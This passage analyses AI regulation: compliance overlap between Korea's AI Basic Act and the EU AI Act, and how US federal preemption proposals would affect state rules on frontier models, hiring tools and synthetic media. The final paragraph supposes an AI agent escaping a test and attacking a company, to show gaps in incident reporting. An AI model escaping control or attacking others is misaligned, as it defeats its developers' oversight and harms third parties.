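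A company that sells the same tool in several places faces less than the full cost of compliance in each place after the first. Companies must make efforts to carry out an impact assessment in Korea, and they can reuse one done for the EU. But they have to classify the tool again, because a high-risk use in the EU isn't always high-impact in Korea. Korean businesses complained of "double regulation" before the Act took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days*. In November the vice-chair of the government's AI strategy committee promised to make ministries draft their own AI laws around the Basic Act, as Cho (조, 2026) reported in *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*.

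The EU's Omnibus is part of a similar effort to reduce overlap and followed sustained pressure from industry, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Its largest saving for most companies is temporary, because it only delays the high-risk duties.

### What a federal law would displace

In the United States, companies face different rules in different states. Proposals for a single national standard treat the three kinds of rule very differently.

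In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It made exceptions for criminal laws and for general laws that treat AI like other technology. States could not have enforced California's labelling duties, Colorado's rules on consequential decisions or any state law on frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

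President Trump then turned to the courts, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The department joined the case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Holistic AI (2026), which sells AI compliance software. Colorado replaced the law before a court had decided whether it was valid.

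The 2026 proposals distinguish between developing AI and using it. The White House's March framework would bar states from regulating development, and the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate development. Both would mainly affect capability-based and developer-based rules. SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois place duties on companies because they train powerful models, and AB 1 would do the same if California passed it.

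State sector-based rules would mostly survive the draft Act. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment and Colorado's new law concern what employers, lenders and others do with an AI system. Rules that apply to the vendor would be easier to challenge, because a vendor could describe a bias test as part of development.

Only some output-based rules would remain in force. A sponsor's office has already listed part of California's watermark law for removal, but the state's duties on social media platforms look safer because they concern distribution. Laws against publishing fake intimate images concern what people do with the output. Minnesota's ban on letting users create such images is a harder case, since a company can obey it either by changing the model or by blocking requests on its website.

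The draft would therefore remove the state rules that differ least. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they differ mainly in details such as whether a developer has 72 hours or 15 days to report one. By contrast, a company selling hiring tools faces bias audits in New York City, liability for discriminatory effects in Illinois and notices in Colorado.

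Supporters reasonably respond that a vendor can switch off a feature in one city, but a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state would in effect decide how everyone builds models. But Congress could deal with that by setting a national rule of equal strength. SB 53 already allows for this by letting the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law.

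The outcome depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. In September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, which would be stronger than anything in SB 53. If Congress displaced the state laws and added nothing, a developer whose agent escaped a test would have no AI-specific duty anywhere in the country to report it. The word "specifically" in the Great American AI Act would still allow general state law to apply, so a company that the agent had attacked could still sue for negligence.
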